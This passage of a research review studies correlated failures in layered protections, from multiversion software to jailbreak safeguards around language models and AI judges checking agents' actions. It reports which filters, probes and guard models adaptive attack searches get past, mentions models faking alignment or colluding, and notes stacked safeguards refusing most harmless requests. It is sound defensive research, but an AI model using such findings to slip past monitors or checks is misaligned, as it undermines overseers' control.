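Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same population, so an input that is hard for one is, on average, just as hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, examined what happens when a manager makes the teams work differently, for example by giving them different programming languages or testing methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the joint failure rate is

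E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, both methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose again that two safety layers each miss 10% of harmful requests overall, including 90% of a hard tenth, but that the hard tenth is different for each layer. About 0.2% of harmful requests then get past both layers, compared with 1% under the product rule and 8% when the layers share the same hard tenth.

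It is hard to show that a real pair is like this. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between difficulty functions in Knight and Leveson's data. They found a negative one in another experiment, in which researchers had planted errors in programs, but Littlewood and colleagues describe this case as rather contrived. Establishing the negative correlation also took 13 programs made by one method and 29 by the other, far more than any ordinary project would write.

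Even without a negative correlation, using different methods should work better than repeating one, provided that they produce equally reliable programs. Littlewood and Miller proved that, for systems that work as long as at least one version works, the best choice is to spread the versions as evenly as possible over the available methods. With five versions and three methods, a 2–2–1 split is better than 3–1–1. But if the second method produces much less reliable programs than the first, this can outweigh the benefit of using a different method.

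Keeping teams apart can also make shared errors harder to catch. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because this would have required restricting communication between software and system engineers. That communication is an important defence against errors in the requirements, which would affect every version.

Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers must measure the dependence between versions rather than assume independence. The easiest way to check a finished system is to test the versions together, but confirming a low failure rate takes many tests. To be 99% confident that a system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, a tester needs about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure. If a company uses the product rule to claim that two filters with 1% miss rates together miss one harmful request in 10,000, it would need about 46,000 harmful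 test requests with no joint misses to support that claim directly with the same confidence.

### Common causes and the beta factor

Engineers who duplicate pumps, valves and sensors have long allowed for the duplicates failing together. A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause disables several components. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, give the example of two pressure sensors that share one connection to a pipe. If solids block the connection, neither sensor can detect high pressure. The solids are the root cause, and the shared connection is a coupling factor. Other coupling factors include shared software, maintenance staff, procedures or location.

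The most widely used way to put a number on this is the beta factor, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It is the fraction β of a component's failures that have a common cause. If a component fails at rate λ, it suffers common-cause failures at rate βλ and individual failures at rate (1 − β)λ. Take two identical components, either of which can do the job alone, and suppose that workers find and repair any hidden failures at intervals of τ. The average probability that both are out of order when needed is about

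[(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2

If λτ is 0.02, a single component is out of order about 1% of the time. Adding a second would make the system 75 times as reliable if β were zero, but only 16 times as reliable if β is 5%, with common causes accounting for four-fifths of the remaining risk. At that β, a second component cannot improve reliability by more than a factor of 20 (1/β), however good the components are.

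When failures are rare, β is nearly equal to φ. An international safety standard, IEC 61508, has a checklist of 37 questions for estimating β. The estimates range from 0.5% to 5% for the computers that process the signals, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for devices such as valves. A φ of 0.43 is more than four times the highest estimate of 10%. The checklist is a rough guide, however. Rausand and Lundteigen note criticism that its scores seem arbitrary, and that fixing one or a few of the problems it covers does not change β.

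The basic beta-factor model assumes that a common cause always disables every component, so adding components doesn't lower the risk from common causes. In the shared-difficulty model, each extra layer still helps a little. Which model is more realistic for a stack of AI safety layers depends on what the layers share. If they all rely on one server, another layer on that server won't help when it goes down. But another layer may catch a few more harmful requests if the layers only tend to fail on the same ones.

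Ghanem lists what AI components may share: training data, an underlying model, a training procedure or vendor, tools and prompts, a method of checking, and a standard to check against. Engineers call these coupling factors. Buying from a second vendor removes only some of them, since both vendors may have trained on much of the same public text. A widely used standard for verifying software requires technical, managerial and financial independence, but two organisations can meet all three requirements and still use the same model. Ghanem also notes that a human reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming an opinion is no longer independent of it.

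A checker may therefore be independent of one component but not of another. Ghanem proposes measuring each pair's independence by dividing its observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if failures were independent, so a ratio of 1 means independent failures. Two layers with 10% miss rates and a φ of 0.43 have a ratio of 4.9. For the pair of programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment that failed together 323 times, the ratio is more than 1,000. Ghanem hypothesizes that AI systems that write, defend and test software will fail together if they come from the same model family, but nobody has yet measured this across all three roles.

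### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

Where nobody can measure the correlation, researchers can at least ask which conditions would defeat several protections at once. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, did this for seven techniques that developers use, or might use, to make AI systems safe:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people rate highly.
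- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of those ratings with ones from another AI, which follows written principles.
- In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or suppresses them.
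- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AIs, and developers use the combined result to train a stronger one.

They then judged whether each technique is vulnerable to seven conditions. Developers may refuse to accept the "safety tax", the extra cost or lost performance that a technique entails. Models may become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps. They may learn early in training to fake good behaviour. Several AIs may collude. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, may make a model misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Judging an answer may turn out to be no easier than producing it. And a model may generalise from its safety training in dangerous ways, for example by behaving well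 only in situations that resemble the training.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard-to-judge answers | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
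| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

("Yes" means that Dung and Mai consider the technique vulnerable.)

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share nearly all of their weaknesses. The last two have the same weaknesses, and RLHF differs from them only in that it gives AIs no opportunity to collude. A developer who used all three would still have no protection against five of the seven conditions. Dung and Mai say the weaknesses overlap because all three techniques fit into the same standard training process and depend on answers being easier to judge than to produce. Developers give up little performance to use these techniques. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have far fewer weaknesses, but developers would have to give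 up a lot of performance to use them.

Dung and Mai single out debate and representation engineering as a complementary pair. Debate can expose a deceptive model, which representation engineering may fail to do. Representation engineering withstands the conditions that threaten debate, except bad generalisation, which threatens both. It is less certain whether developers could afford both techniques, because the cost of debate is unclear. Dung and Mai also note that it is an open question whether debate works in practice.

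According to the same table, representation engineering and Scientist AI share no weaknesses. Dung and Mai do not recommend this pair, and it would have Scientist AI's high cost. It also isn't clear that Scientist AI can be combined with existing training methods.

The table records the judgement of two researchers, who call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". They count a technique as vulnerable to a condition if the condition gives it a non-negligible chance of failing, but they don't estimate that chance or how often the condition arises. Two techniques vulnerable to deception might each fail in 1% of deceptive models or in 90% of them, and the correlation between their failures would be very different in the two cases. The table is therefore useful for choosing which combinations to test, but not for calculating a joint failure rate. It also covers only ways of training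 or modifying a model, not monitors and other safeguards that limit the damage from an unsafe model.

Some of the table's entries also conflict with the text around them. Dung and Mai write that AIs working on different parts of a task under iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table shows the technique as safe from both. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four weaknesses instead of two. They also call capability growth a weakness of Scientist AI, while the table leaves this open. One passage says that representation engineering is not prone to bad generalisation, but elsewhere they call this a key weakness of the technique, and the table also lists it as one. If that passage were right, debate and representation engineering would share no weakness. The analysis deserves the most confidence on RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation,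 because their entries have no such conflicts and their shared training process gives a concrete reason for their overlap.

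## Seven safeguards around one language model, measured together

Dung and Mai's table cannot provide joint failure rates, which have to come from experiments. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around a language model, attacked them separately and together, and counted how often the attacks produced a harmful answer. They point out that nobody had measured whether any two such safeguards fail on different inputs. They published the study in August 2026 and revised it substantially in November. The figures below come from the revision unless otherwise noted.

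The safeguards work in different ways:

- A likelihood filter blocks prompts containing passages that the model finds improbable.
- A token-anomaly filter blocks prompts that look odd on the surface, without using any model.
- Two probes read the model's internal activity, one early in its computation and one midway through.
- A priming prompt is a standing instruction that makes the model readier to refuse.
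- An aggregator runs several slightly altered copies of the prompt and goes with the majority, either refusing or answering.
- A guard model classifies both the prompt and the answer.

Alotaibi and Ahmed set the filters and probes to block about 1% of 805 ordinary instructions. Their main target was Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 that is fairly vulnerable to attacks. They repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B-chat, a model of the same age and size that refuses much more often.

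Two automated adversaries used different methods to search for prompts that would get answers to 100 harmful requests. The long search tried a median of 720 prompts per request, and the short search tried 24. Both were adaptive, meaning that they used the identity of the safeguard to adjust their search. Each ran three times against every safeguard with fresh random choices, for 300 attempts per adversary on each safeguard. An automated grader classified each answer as harmful or not.

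These are the results for Vicuna with one safeguard at a time:

| Safeguard | Long search succeeds | Short search succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% |
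| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Against the long search, the guard model stops nearly everything and the aggregator helps a little. The other five make no measurable difference, since their results are all within the margin of error for the undefended model (69% to 79%). Each search against a safeguard got more total computation than the search against the undefended model, so the two 75% figures don't mean that a safeguard helped the attacker.

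Some of these five safeguards work well against other attacks. The likelihood filter blocked all 100 prompts from an older kind of attack but none of those from the long search. The middle probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests when they were made directly, but none of the 300 prompts from the long search. The early probe seems to detect topics more than harm, since it distinguished two harmless collections of text better than it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

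### Three questions about overlap

To find out whether two safeguards fail together, one could attack each of them, list the requests that succeeded, and compare the lists. But an adaptive adversary submits different prompts to different safeguards, even when it wants the same thing from both. The lists therefore show which *requests* are vulnerable, and not whether any single *prompt* gets past both safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that people tend to treat as one:

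- **Separate attacks:** if an adversary attacks each safeguard on its own, does it succeed on the same requests?
- **Shared prompts:** if two safeguards receive the same prompt, do they both miss it?
- **Assembled stack:** how often does an adversary succeed when it attacks all the layers at once?

The answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the answer to another. Suppose an adversary can beat each of two safeguards on all 100 requests, but only with prompts that the other safeguard would block. Attacking each safeguard separately would then show complete overlap in the requests that succeed, although no prompt in the test gets past both. The pair may still be unsafe, because an adversary attacking both at once can search for prompts that beat both, which the separate attacks weren't looking for. The safeguards may also behave differently together, since some change the prompt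 or the model's instructions.

For the two filters, different ways of measuring their combined protection give very different results. The long search succeeds on 72% of requests with only the likelihood filter in place and on 74% with only the token-anomaly filter. The product rule predicts 53% for the pair, but the separate attacks both succeeded on 65% of requests. On a shared set of prompts, 73% got a harmful answer past both filters. When the adversary attacked the assembled pair, it succeeded on 72% of requests, so adding the token-anomaly filter to the likelihood filter did not lower the success rate.

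### Two attacks on an undefended model

The six safeguards other than the guard model form fifteen pairs. For separate attacks, the error correlation φ within a pair ranged from 0.488 to 0.646 and averaged 0.585. This looks like strong evidence that the safeguards share blind spots.

To check, Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the long search three times against Vicuna with no safeguards and correlated the runs with each other. The three correlations were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620. The runs correlate because some requests are easier to get answered than others, but luck in the search keeps the correlation below 1. Two safeguards that did nothing would therefore show a correlation of about 0.62.

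Only five of the fifteen pairs exceed this control, and the largest excess, for the two probes, is 0.026. The three control values themselves differ by up to 0.094, and the typical 95% interval for a pair is 0.343 wide, so an excess of 0.026 is indistinguishable from noise. The six pairs that include the guard model have much lower correlations, from 0.014 to 0.110, mainly because the guard blocks almost everything, which leaves little variation to correlate.

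The safeguards are still not independent. A correlation of 0.6 is far from zero, and the product rule fails badly for these measurements. But the experiment gives no evidence that a blind spot shared by a particular pair of safeguards is the cause. All the measurements share one large component, Vicuna itself. An attack that gets past a filter still has to get a harmful answer out of the model, so every figure in the table above reflects the model's own resistance as well as the safeguard's.

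Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated how much of the overlap comes from shared difficulty, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. They measured a request's difficulty by how often the undefended model complied with it. When they controlled for difficulty, the average correlation among the fifteen pairs fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. Using another method, which infers difficulty from all the runs at once, they attributed 83% of the correlation to difficulty.

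On Llama-2, accounting for difficulty lowered the average correlation by only 34%, from 0.285 to 0.187. The long search succeeded on only about 15% of requests there even without safeguards, and the three control correlations ranged from 0.171 to 0.504, which is too wide a range to tell whether any pair exceeds the control. The 71% measured on Vicuna under one kind of attack is therefore not a general estimate of how much difficulty matters.

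### Giving every safeguard the same prompts

To answer the question about shared prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 100 final prompts from each of eight searches, one against each of the seven safeguards and one against the bare model. They then gave all 800 prompts to every safeguard.

The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none of the prompts, so every answer came straight from Vicuna. Both therefore have a correlation of exactly 1 with each other and with no safeguard at all. A correlation of 1 between two safeguards would normally mean that they have identical blind spots, but here it reflects only their inactivity. The token-anomaly filter and the middle probe were almost as inactive, blocking 7 and 30 prompts respectively. The guard model blocked 786.

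Four of the seven safeguards therefore had almost no effect on these prompts, so correlations between them are not evidence about their mechanisms. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the undefended model in any test of this kind. Without it, they could have mistaken these correlations for proof that very different safeguards fail together.

The comparison with no safeguard also shows that a safeguard can block many prompts yet add little protection. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but nearly all of them would have failed anyway, and its results correlated at 0.965 with those of the bare model. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295, but many of those would have succeeded, and its correlation with the bare model was 0.520.

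This part of the experiment used only one of the three runs, so it doesn't control for chance the way the part on separate attacks does.

### Attacking the assembled stack

Someone deploying the safeguards mostly wants to know what gets through all of them together. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the long search directly against the full stack, against a six-layer stack without the guard model, and against four pairs. They compared each result with two simpler figures. The first was the share of requests on which every separate attack had succeeded, which a developer might use to predict the stack's performance from tests of individual safeguards. The second was the result for the best safeguard alone.

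| Stack | Attacked as assembled | Predicted from separate attacks | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2.3% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Six, without the guard model | 57.3% | 47.3% | 64.7% |
| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle probe and priming prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly filter and aggregator | 66% | 59% | 65% |

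The full stack let through 7 of 300 attempts and the guard model alone let through 9, a difference that could easily be chance. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member, so adding the weaker one brought no measured benefit.

The six-layer stack outperformed its best single layer by about seven points. On Llama-2, however, the stack let through 6.3%, more than the 5.3% that the priming prompt let through alone.

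Predictions based on separate attacks were too optimistic in every case where an error could be detected. The six-layer stack let through ten percentage points more attacks than predicted on Vicuna, and 6.3% instead of the predicted 1.3% on Llama-2. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute these gaps to interactions between the layers, which tests of one layer at a time cannot detect.

For the pairs, luck in the search is enough to explain the gap. Each run against undefended Vicuna succeeds on 74% of requests, and two runs have a correlation of 0.62. By the formula for two layers, both runs succeed on about

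0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

of the requests. Combining two separate runs in this way therefore makes a completely undefended model look seven points safer than it is. The gaps for the four pairs are between seven and nine points. With six runs, it is more likely that at least one fails through bad luck, so the error should be larger still. Whatever the cause, a developer who relied on the prediction would have overestimated the stack.

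The product rule does even worse if the six members' results are multiplied directly, which gives 14% instead of the stack's 57.3%. But this counts Vicuna's own resistance six times. Counting it once and applying the proportional reduction that each safeguard achieved alone gives about 64%, and the stack did somewhat better than that. On this reading, the six layers together fell short mainly because most of them gave so little protection individually, not because they undermined each other.

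### Harmless requests and interactions between layers

The best evidence that the layers interact comes from harmless requests, because testing them involves no search whose luck could affect the results. Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones. Their count of false refusals includes requests that the model itself declined.

When the safeguards were tested one at a time, 60 of the 100 requests were refused by at least one of them. If their refusals had been independent, the total would have been about 81, so the refusals overlapped a good deal. Overlap is an advantage for false refusals, because two layers that refuse the same harmless request do no more damage than one.

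The full stack refused 83 requests, including all 60 that at least one safeguard refused when run alone and 23 that none did. The interactions therefore added slightly more refusals than the overlap had avoided.

Alotaibi and Ahmed trace this to the priming prompt and the aggregator, neither of which blocks anything itself. The priming prompt changes the model's instructions, while the aggregator changes the prompt and takes a vote on the answers. Together they produce refusals that neither produces alone. Interactions can also weaken protection. In an example from *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024), a later defence overrides the changes made by an earlier one, making the earlier one ineffective.

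The stack did even worse on 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a collection designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. Vicuna alone refused 16% of them, at least one safeguard refused 90%, and the assembled stack refused 398 of 400.

Both collections are close to the boundary of what a model should refuse, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. The thresholds also transferred poorly between kinds of text. The middle probe was set to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, but a quarter of the harmless counterparts were refused when it was in place.

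The full stack stopped two more attempts out of 300 than the guard model alone, but false refusals rose from 26% to 83%, an increase few developers would accept for so small a gain.

### The guard model under a different adversary

The short search gives a reason for caution about relying on the guard model alone, which the evidence so far might lead a developer to do. It gets past the guard model on 19% of requests, compared with 3% for the long search. Yet the short search is much weaker against undefended Vicuna, succeeding on 22% of requests compared with 74%, as one would expect with a thirtieth of the effort.

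Only the short search beat the guard on 55 attempts, only the long search on 6, and both on 3. Extra effort can't explain the short search's greater success, because it made far fewer tries. An attacker who used both methods would have got past the guard on 64 of 300 attempts, or 21%.

The ranking of the other safeguards changes too. The priming prompt made no difference to the long search, but it cut the short search's success rate from 22% to 7%, the best result of any single safeguard against that adversary. The guard model and the priming prompt might make a good pair, since each works well against the search that the other handles poorly. Alotaibi and Ahmed did not include this combination among the four pairs they assembled. The priming prompt also causes more false refusals than any other safeguard.

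The finding about correlations did hold up under the short search. The control correlation averaged 0.296, and only one of the fifteen pairs exceeded it, by 0.030. Tests with two very different adversaries therefore showed no sign that particular pairs of safeguards fail together more than repeated attacks on the bare model do.

Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that any figure for a safeguard's strength, or for its overlap with another, applies only to a particular combination of stack, adversary and model. For example, the 2.3% for the full stack comes from the long search against Vicuna, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the stack's general miss rate.

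### Stronger models and better combinations

Both models were three years old when the study appeared, and far weaker than current ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose Vicuna as their main target because an adversary can sometimes beat it, and a safeguard that never fails has no failures to correlate. On Llama-2, the full stack blocked all 300 attempts, but it also refused all the harmless requests. Developers most want to know about effective safeguards, but Alotaibi and Ahmed say that measuring the overlap between them remains an unsolved problem.

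Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 safeguards against 19 attacks and viewed layering more favourably. On Vicuna and GPT-3.5, the best single safeguard in their comparison reduced the success of five representative attacks by an average of 80%. A combination of six safeguards, applied across the input and output, reduced it by 97.4%.

They then tried their three recommended combinations on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Attack success fell by between 85% and 100%, and false refusals ranged from 1.2% to 8% on 250 harmless prompts. A stack with several layers therefore doesn't have to refuse four in five harmless requests.

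One likely reason for the difference is that Luo and Han selected safeguards for how well they worked and how little they harmed ordinary answers. Their recommended combinations rely mostly on guards that each stop more than half of attacks alone, whereas most of the seven safeguards around Vicuna did nothing against the long search. Combining layers helps more when several of them are useful individually.

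Even these guards fall short of full multiplication. Two that check the model's output reduced attack success by 67.0% and 70.8% alone. If each had stopped its usual share of what the other missed, the pair would have reduced it by about 90%. The actual reduction was 83.7%, which is well above either guard alone but leaves two-thirds more successful attacks than full multiplication would. This comparison is rough because the figures are averages over different kinds of attack.

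Luo and Han's results may also be somewhat optimistic. They chose attacks that worked well on undefended models, and acknowledge that this could miss attacks suited to a particular safeguard. They optimised each stage separately before combining them, and warn that safeguards at different stages may interact. They did not target the strongest commercial models, partly because attack success was close to zero in trial runs.

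Commercial systems also show that strong protection doesn't require so many refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system at Anthropic that uses a probe first, then a probe combined with a separate classifier. It refused about 0.05% of live traffic. This suggests that the 83% reflects the particular stack tested here rather than layering in general, although the two figures aren't comparable because most live traffic is nowhere near the boundary.

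### Noisy grading and a corrected design

The automated grader was another source of error. When Alotaibi and Ahmed submitted the same answer twice, the grader's verdict on whether the attack had succeeded changed 4.7% of the time, so they had it grade each answer five times and took the majority verdict. It also declined to grade 240 of the 8,003 answers. A second grader judged most of these to be successful attacks, so counting them as failures would have understated the attack success rate by seven to nine percentage points for most safeguards.

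One of the two researchers then labelled 618 answers, mostly difficult ones, without knowing the automated graders' verdicts. The researcher judged 494 of them harmful, while the graders judged 402 harmful. Using the human labels raised measured attack success by up to six points per safeguard. It also lowered the control correlation to 0.594 and left no pair above it, so the main finding holds with either set of labels. The human labels are an imperfect check, though, because they all came from one person, who was also an author.

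A more serious problem with the August version was that it ran each search only once, and the searches shared their random choices. If two safeguards neither blocked anything nor changed the search's goal, the adversary repeated the same search against both. The results then differed only by grading noise, which made the safeguards look more alike than they were. That version reported correlations between 0.30 and 0.75 and had no control to compare them with. The revision gave every run its own random choices and added the control.

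Some conclusions changed substantially between the August and November versions. In August, the six-layer stack let through none of 100 requests, although the prediction based on separate attacks was 19%, and the researchers concluded that such predictions were too pessimistic. In November, they concluded the opposite. The way they set the thresholds may explain part of the change. In August, they had used the same harmless prompts to set the thresholds and to measure false refusals. When they set the thresholds on other text, the long search's success rate against the token-anomaly filter rose from 35% to 64%.

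The results depended on the number of runs. On Vicuna, no pair exceeded the control after two runs, but five did after three. On Llama-2, the control correlation fell from 0.504 after two runs to 0.304 after three. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that a control based on a single pair of runs is unreliable. They had only three pairs of runs themselves, so the exact value of 0.620 also deserves some caution.

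At least one study built on the original before the revision appeared. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, published in October, Yang (2026) treats the August experiment as the closest earlier measurement of a whole stack and applies the same correlation to checks on an AI agent's actions.

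## Rules and AI judges that check an agent's actions

An AI agent with the right permissions can delete a database or publish a password with a single command, so developers often check each proposed action before the agent carries it out. Some checks are fixed rules, and others are judges, which are language models that read the proposed action and decide whether to stop it. Yang measured how often such checks miss the same dangerous actions. In the seven-safeguard study, an attack also had to get a harmful answer from the same model to succeed, which made the safeguards look more alike. In Yang's study, each check reads the action directly and decides separately.

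Ordinary code compares the text of the action with the rule set's 174 patterns. The four judges are OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The rules and the judges use the same four verdicts: allow, warn, block, or send to a human for review.

Yang tested them on 1,119 actions whose correct verdicts were known: "block" for 560, "allow" for 379 and "warn" for 180. A miss means letting through one of those 560. Nobody adjusted the actions to get past a particular check, so the results don't measure how well the checks would work against an adaptive adversary.

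### Two pairs of checks

The rules missed 13.4% of the 560 dangerous actions, and Opus missed 10.5%. The product rule predicts that about eight (1.4%) would get past both, and seven (1.3%) did.

Haiku also missed 10.5%. The product rule predicts that Haiku and Opus would both miss 1.1%, or about six actions, but both models missed the same 29, or 5.2%. Haiku missed almost half of the actions that Opus missed, compared with about a tenth overall. The error correlation φ for this pair is 0.43.

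Opus alone provides 3.2 bits of protection against these actions. Adding the rules provides another 3.1 bits, while adding Haiku provides only one.

Yang expresses the overlap as an effective number of layers:

effective layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. The result is the number of independent layers, each with a miss rate of g, that would let through the same share of dangerous actions. For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105) ≈ 0.119, so the pair is worth

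ln 0.0125 / ln 0.119 ≈ 2.06

layers. For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.1054, and the pair is worth

ln 0.0518 / ln 0.1054 ≈ 1.32

The first figure is slightly above 2 because one action fewer than predicted got past both checks.

Two layers that have the same miss rate and miss exactly the same actions score 1, the same as a single layer. If their miss rates differ, the pair scores above 1 even when the weaker layer catches nothing that the stronger one misses, because the pair never lets through more than the stronger layer would alone. The lowest possible score, or floor, is ln(lowest miss rate) / ln(g).

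The floor, the lowest score a pair can get, can be high. Yang also tested a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed 85.7% of dangerous actions. Paired with a judge that misses 10%, the list would score at least 1.87, even if it caught nothing the judge missed. With the four judges, it scored between 1.91 and 1.97, but the floors for those pairs were between 1.83 and 1.88, so the scores are weaker evidence of near-independence than they would be if the floors were close to 1.

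The floors for the main rule set are much lower, so its scores are easier to interpret. These are the results under a stricter scoring, which also counts "send to a human" as a miss:

| Stack | Effective layers | Floor | Dangerous actions let through, of 560 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 1.22–1.44 | 1.02–1.17 | 27–53 |
| Four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 | 19 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.86–2.09 | 1.01–1.09 | 7–14 |
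| Rules and four judges | 2.77 | 1.14 | 2 |

By this scoring, the rules combined with any single judge let through fewer dangerous actions than all four judges together. The 2.77 in the last row is very uncertain because it is based on only two joint misses.

### Why a better layer may add nothing

Adding the layer with the lowest miss rate may not catch the most additional dangerous actions. Yang took each of the four possible sets of three judges and compared adding the rules with adding the fourth judge. Under the stricter scoring, the rules caught 17, 19, 22 and 28 of the dangerous actions that all three judges had missed, while the fourth judge caught 0, 3, 6 and 13. The rules caught more even though, by the same scoring, they missed 13.9% of dangerous actions overall and the judges missed 13.3% on average.

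Yang then added a pack of rules for cloud services, which cut the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But whichever three judges Yang started with, the larger rule set caught no more of the actions they missed than the original did. Nearly every action the new rules caught was one that all four judges already caught. The crude list of 50 patterns did slightly better, catching two or three new actions in each case.

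The cloud rules also show a limitation of the effective number of layers. On the test set where they mattered most, they lowered the score for the rules and Haiku from 1.76 to 1.56, although the same number of actions got past both. The score fell because the rules improved on their own but the pair did not. The score measures how independent the layers are, so a developer also needs the joint miss rate to know how much harm gets through.

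### Unfamiliar actions

The rule set missed an average of 13.4% of the dangerous actions, but the rate varied widely across Yang's three test sets. It missed about 6% in two of them and 52.9% in the third. The two low rates make the rules look better than they are, because Yang's project had used the first set to tune the rules and had added rules whenever an action in the second exposed a gap. The third set covers areas such as cloud accounts, databases and software supply chains, which the standard rules don't target.

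Rules that miss half of these actions add only about one bit of protection, even if their errors are independent of the judge's. An attacker who knows the rules could reduce that to zero by writing an action that matches none of them. Yang warns that a score near 2 in this study does not imply protection against someone who looks for actions that get past both checks.

Yang also did not establish that the rules and the judges err independently. The correlations were close to zero, with a median φ of 0.014 under the stricter scoring, but there were few joint misses. Before collecting new verdicts from the Claude judges, Yang set a standard based on the odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of one check missing are multiplied when the other misses. To count as independent, a pair's ratio had to lie between 0.5 and 2 with reasonable confidence. None of the four pairs met this standard under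 either scoring. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the data were compatible with any ratio from 0.31 to 10.

All four pairs did meet a looser standard, a φ below 0.30. Yang rejected that standard as too weak because GPT-5.5 and Sonnet also met it, even though their errors clearly overlapped.

All three test sets came from the project that built the rules, so Yang also tested 558 risky pieces of code that another team had collected. The rules missed 431 of them, and the three Claude judges missed between 336 and 407. On this code, the rule-and-judge pairs scored only about halfway from complete overlap to independence. Pairs of judges still did much worse, scoring less than a fifth of the way to independence.

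Individual miss rates also varied widely between rounds of testing. Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions by the looser scoring. When Yang repeated the test with the older Sonnet 4.6, it missed only 21, but it wrongly flagged 76 of the 379 harmless actions, compared with four for Sonnet 5. In the original round, the older Opus 4.8 had answered 50 of the 112 batches that Yang sent to Opus 5, often with no notice except in the log. The contrast between the two kinds of pair still held in the repeat, where pairs of judges scored 1.20 to 1.37 and rule-and-judge pairs scored 1.88 to 2.18, so it deserves more confidence than any one check's miss rate.

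### Verdicts that ask for a human

GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human for review, which the other checks rarely did. If a person reliably stops those 47, GPT-5.5 missed only 1.4% of the dangerous actions and was by far the most accurate judge. Its miss rate rises to 9.8%, an ordinary result, if nobody reviews them and they go ahead.

Yang found that counting reviews as catches reversed five conclusions, each time in favour of GPT-5.5. For example, GPT-5.5 appeared to catch 21 dangerous actions that all three Claude judges had missed, but it had blocked only 13 of them and referred the other eight for review.

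Yang had no data on how many dangerous actions human reviewers miss. The correct figure for a particular company lies between the two scorings, depending on how carefully its reviewers work. Yang publishes both so that readers can use the one closer to their own situation.

### Judges from different vendors

Using judges from different companies did very little to make their errors independent in Yang's study. Pairing a fifth judge, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with each of the other four gave between 1.26 and 1.34 effective layers, while pairs of Claude models gave between 1.22 and 1.32. Pairs of GPT-5.5 with a Claude model did slightly better, at 1.34 to 1.44, but Yang has no record of the version or settings used for GPT-5.5, so the difference may not come from the vendor.

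Larger studies of language models have found similar overlap on other tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. The average φ between two models was 0.39, close to Yang's median of 0.43 for pairs of judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

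Kohli summarises this with a formula from survey statistics, which converts n correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With an average correlation of 0.39, no number of judges could be equivalent to more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent votes. A majority vote among the nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Other ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap.

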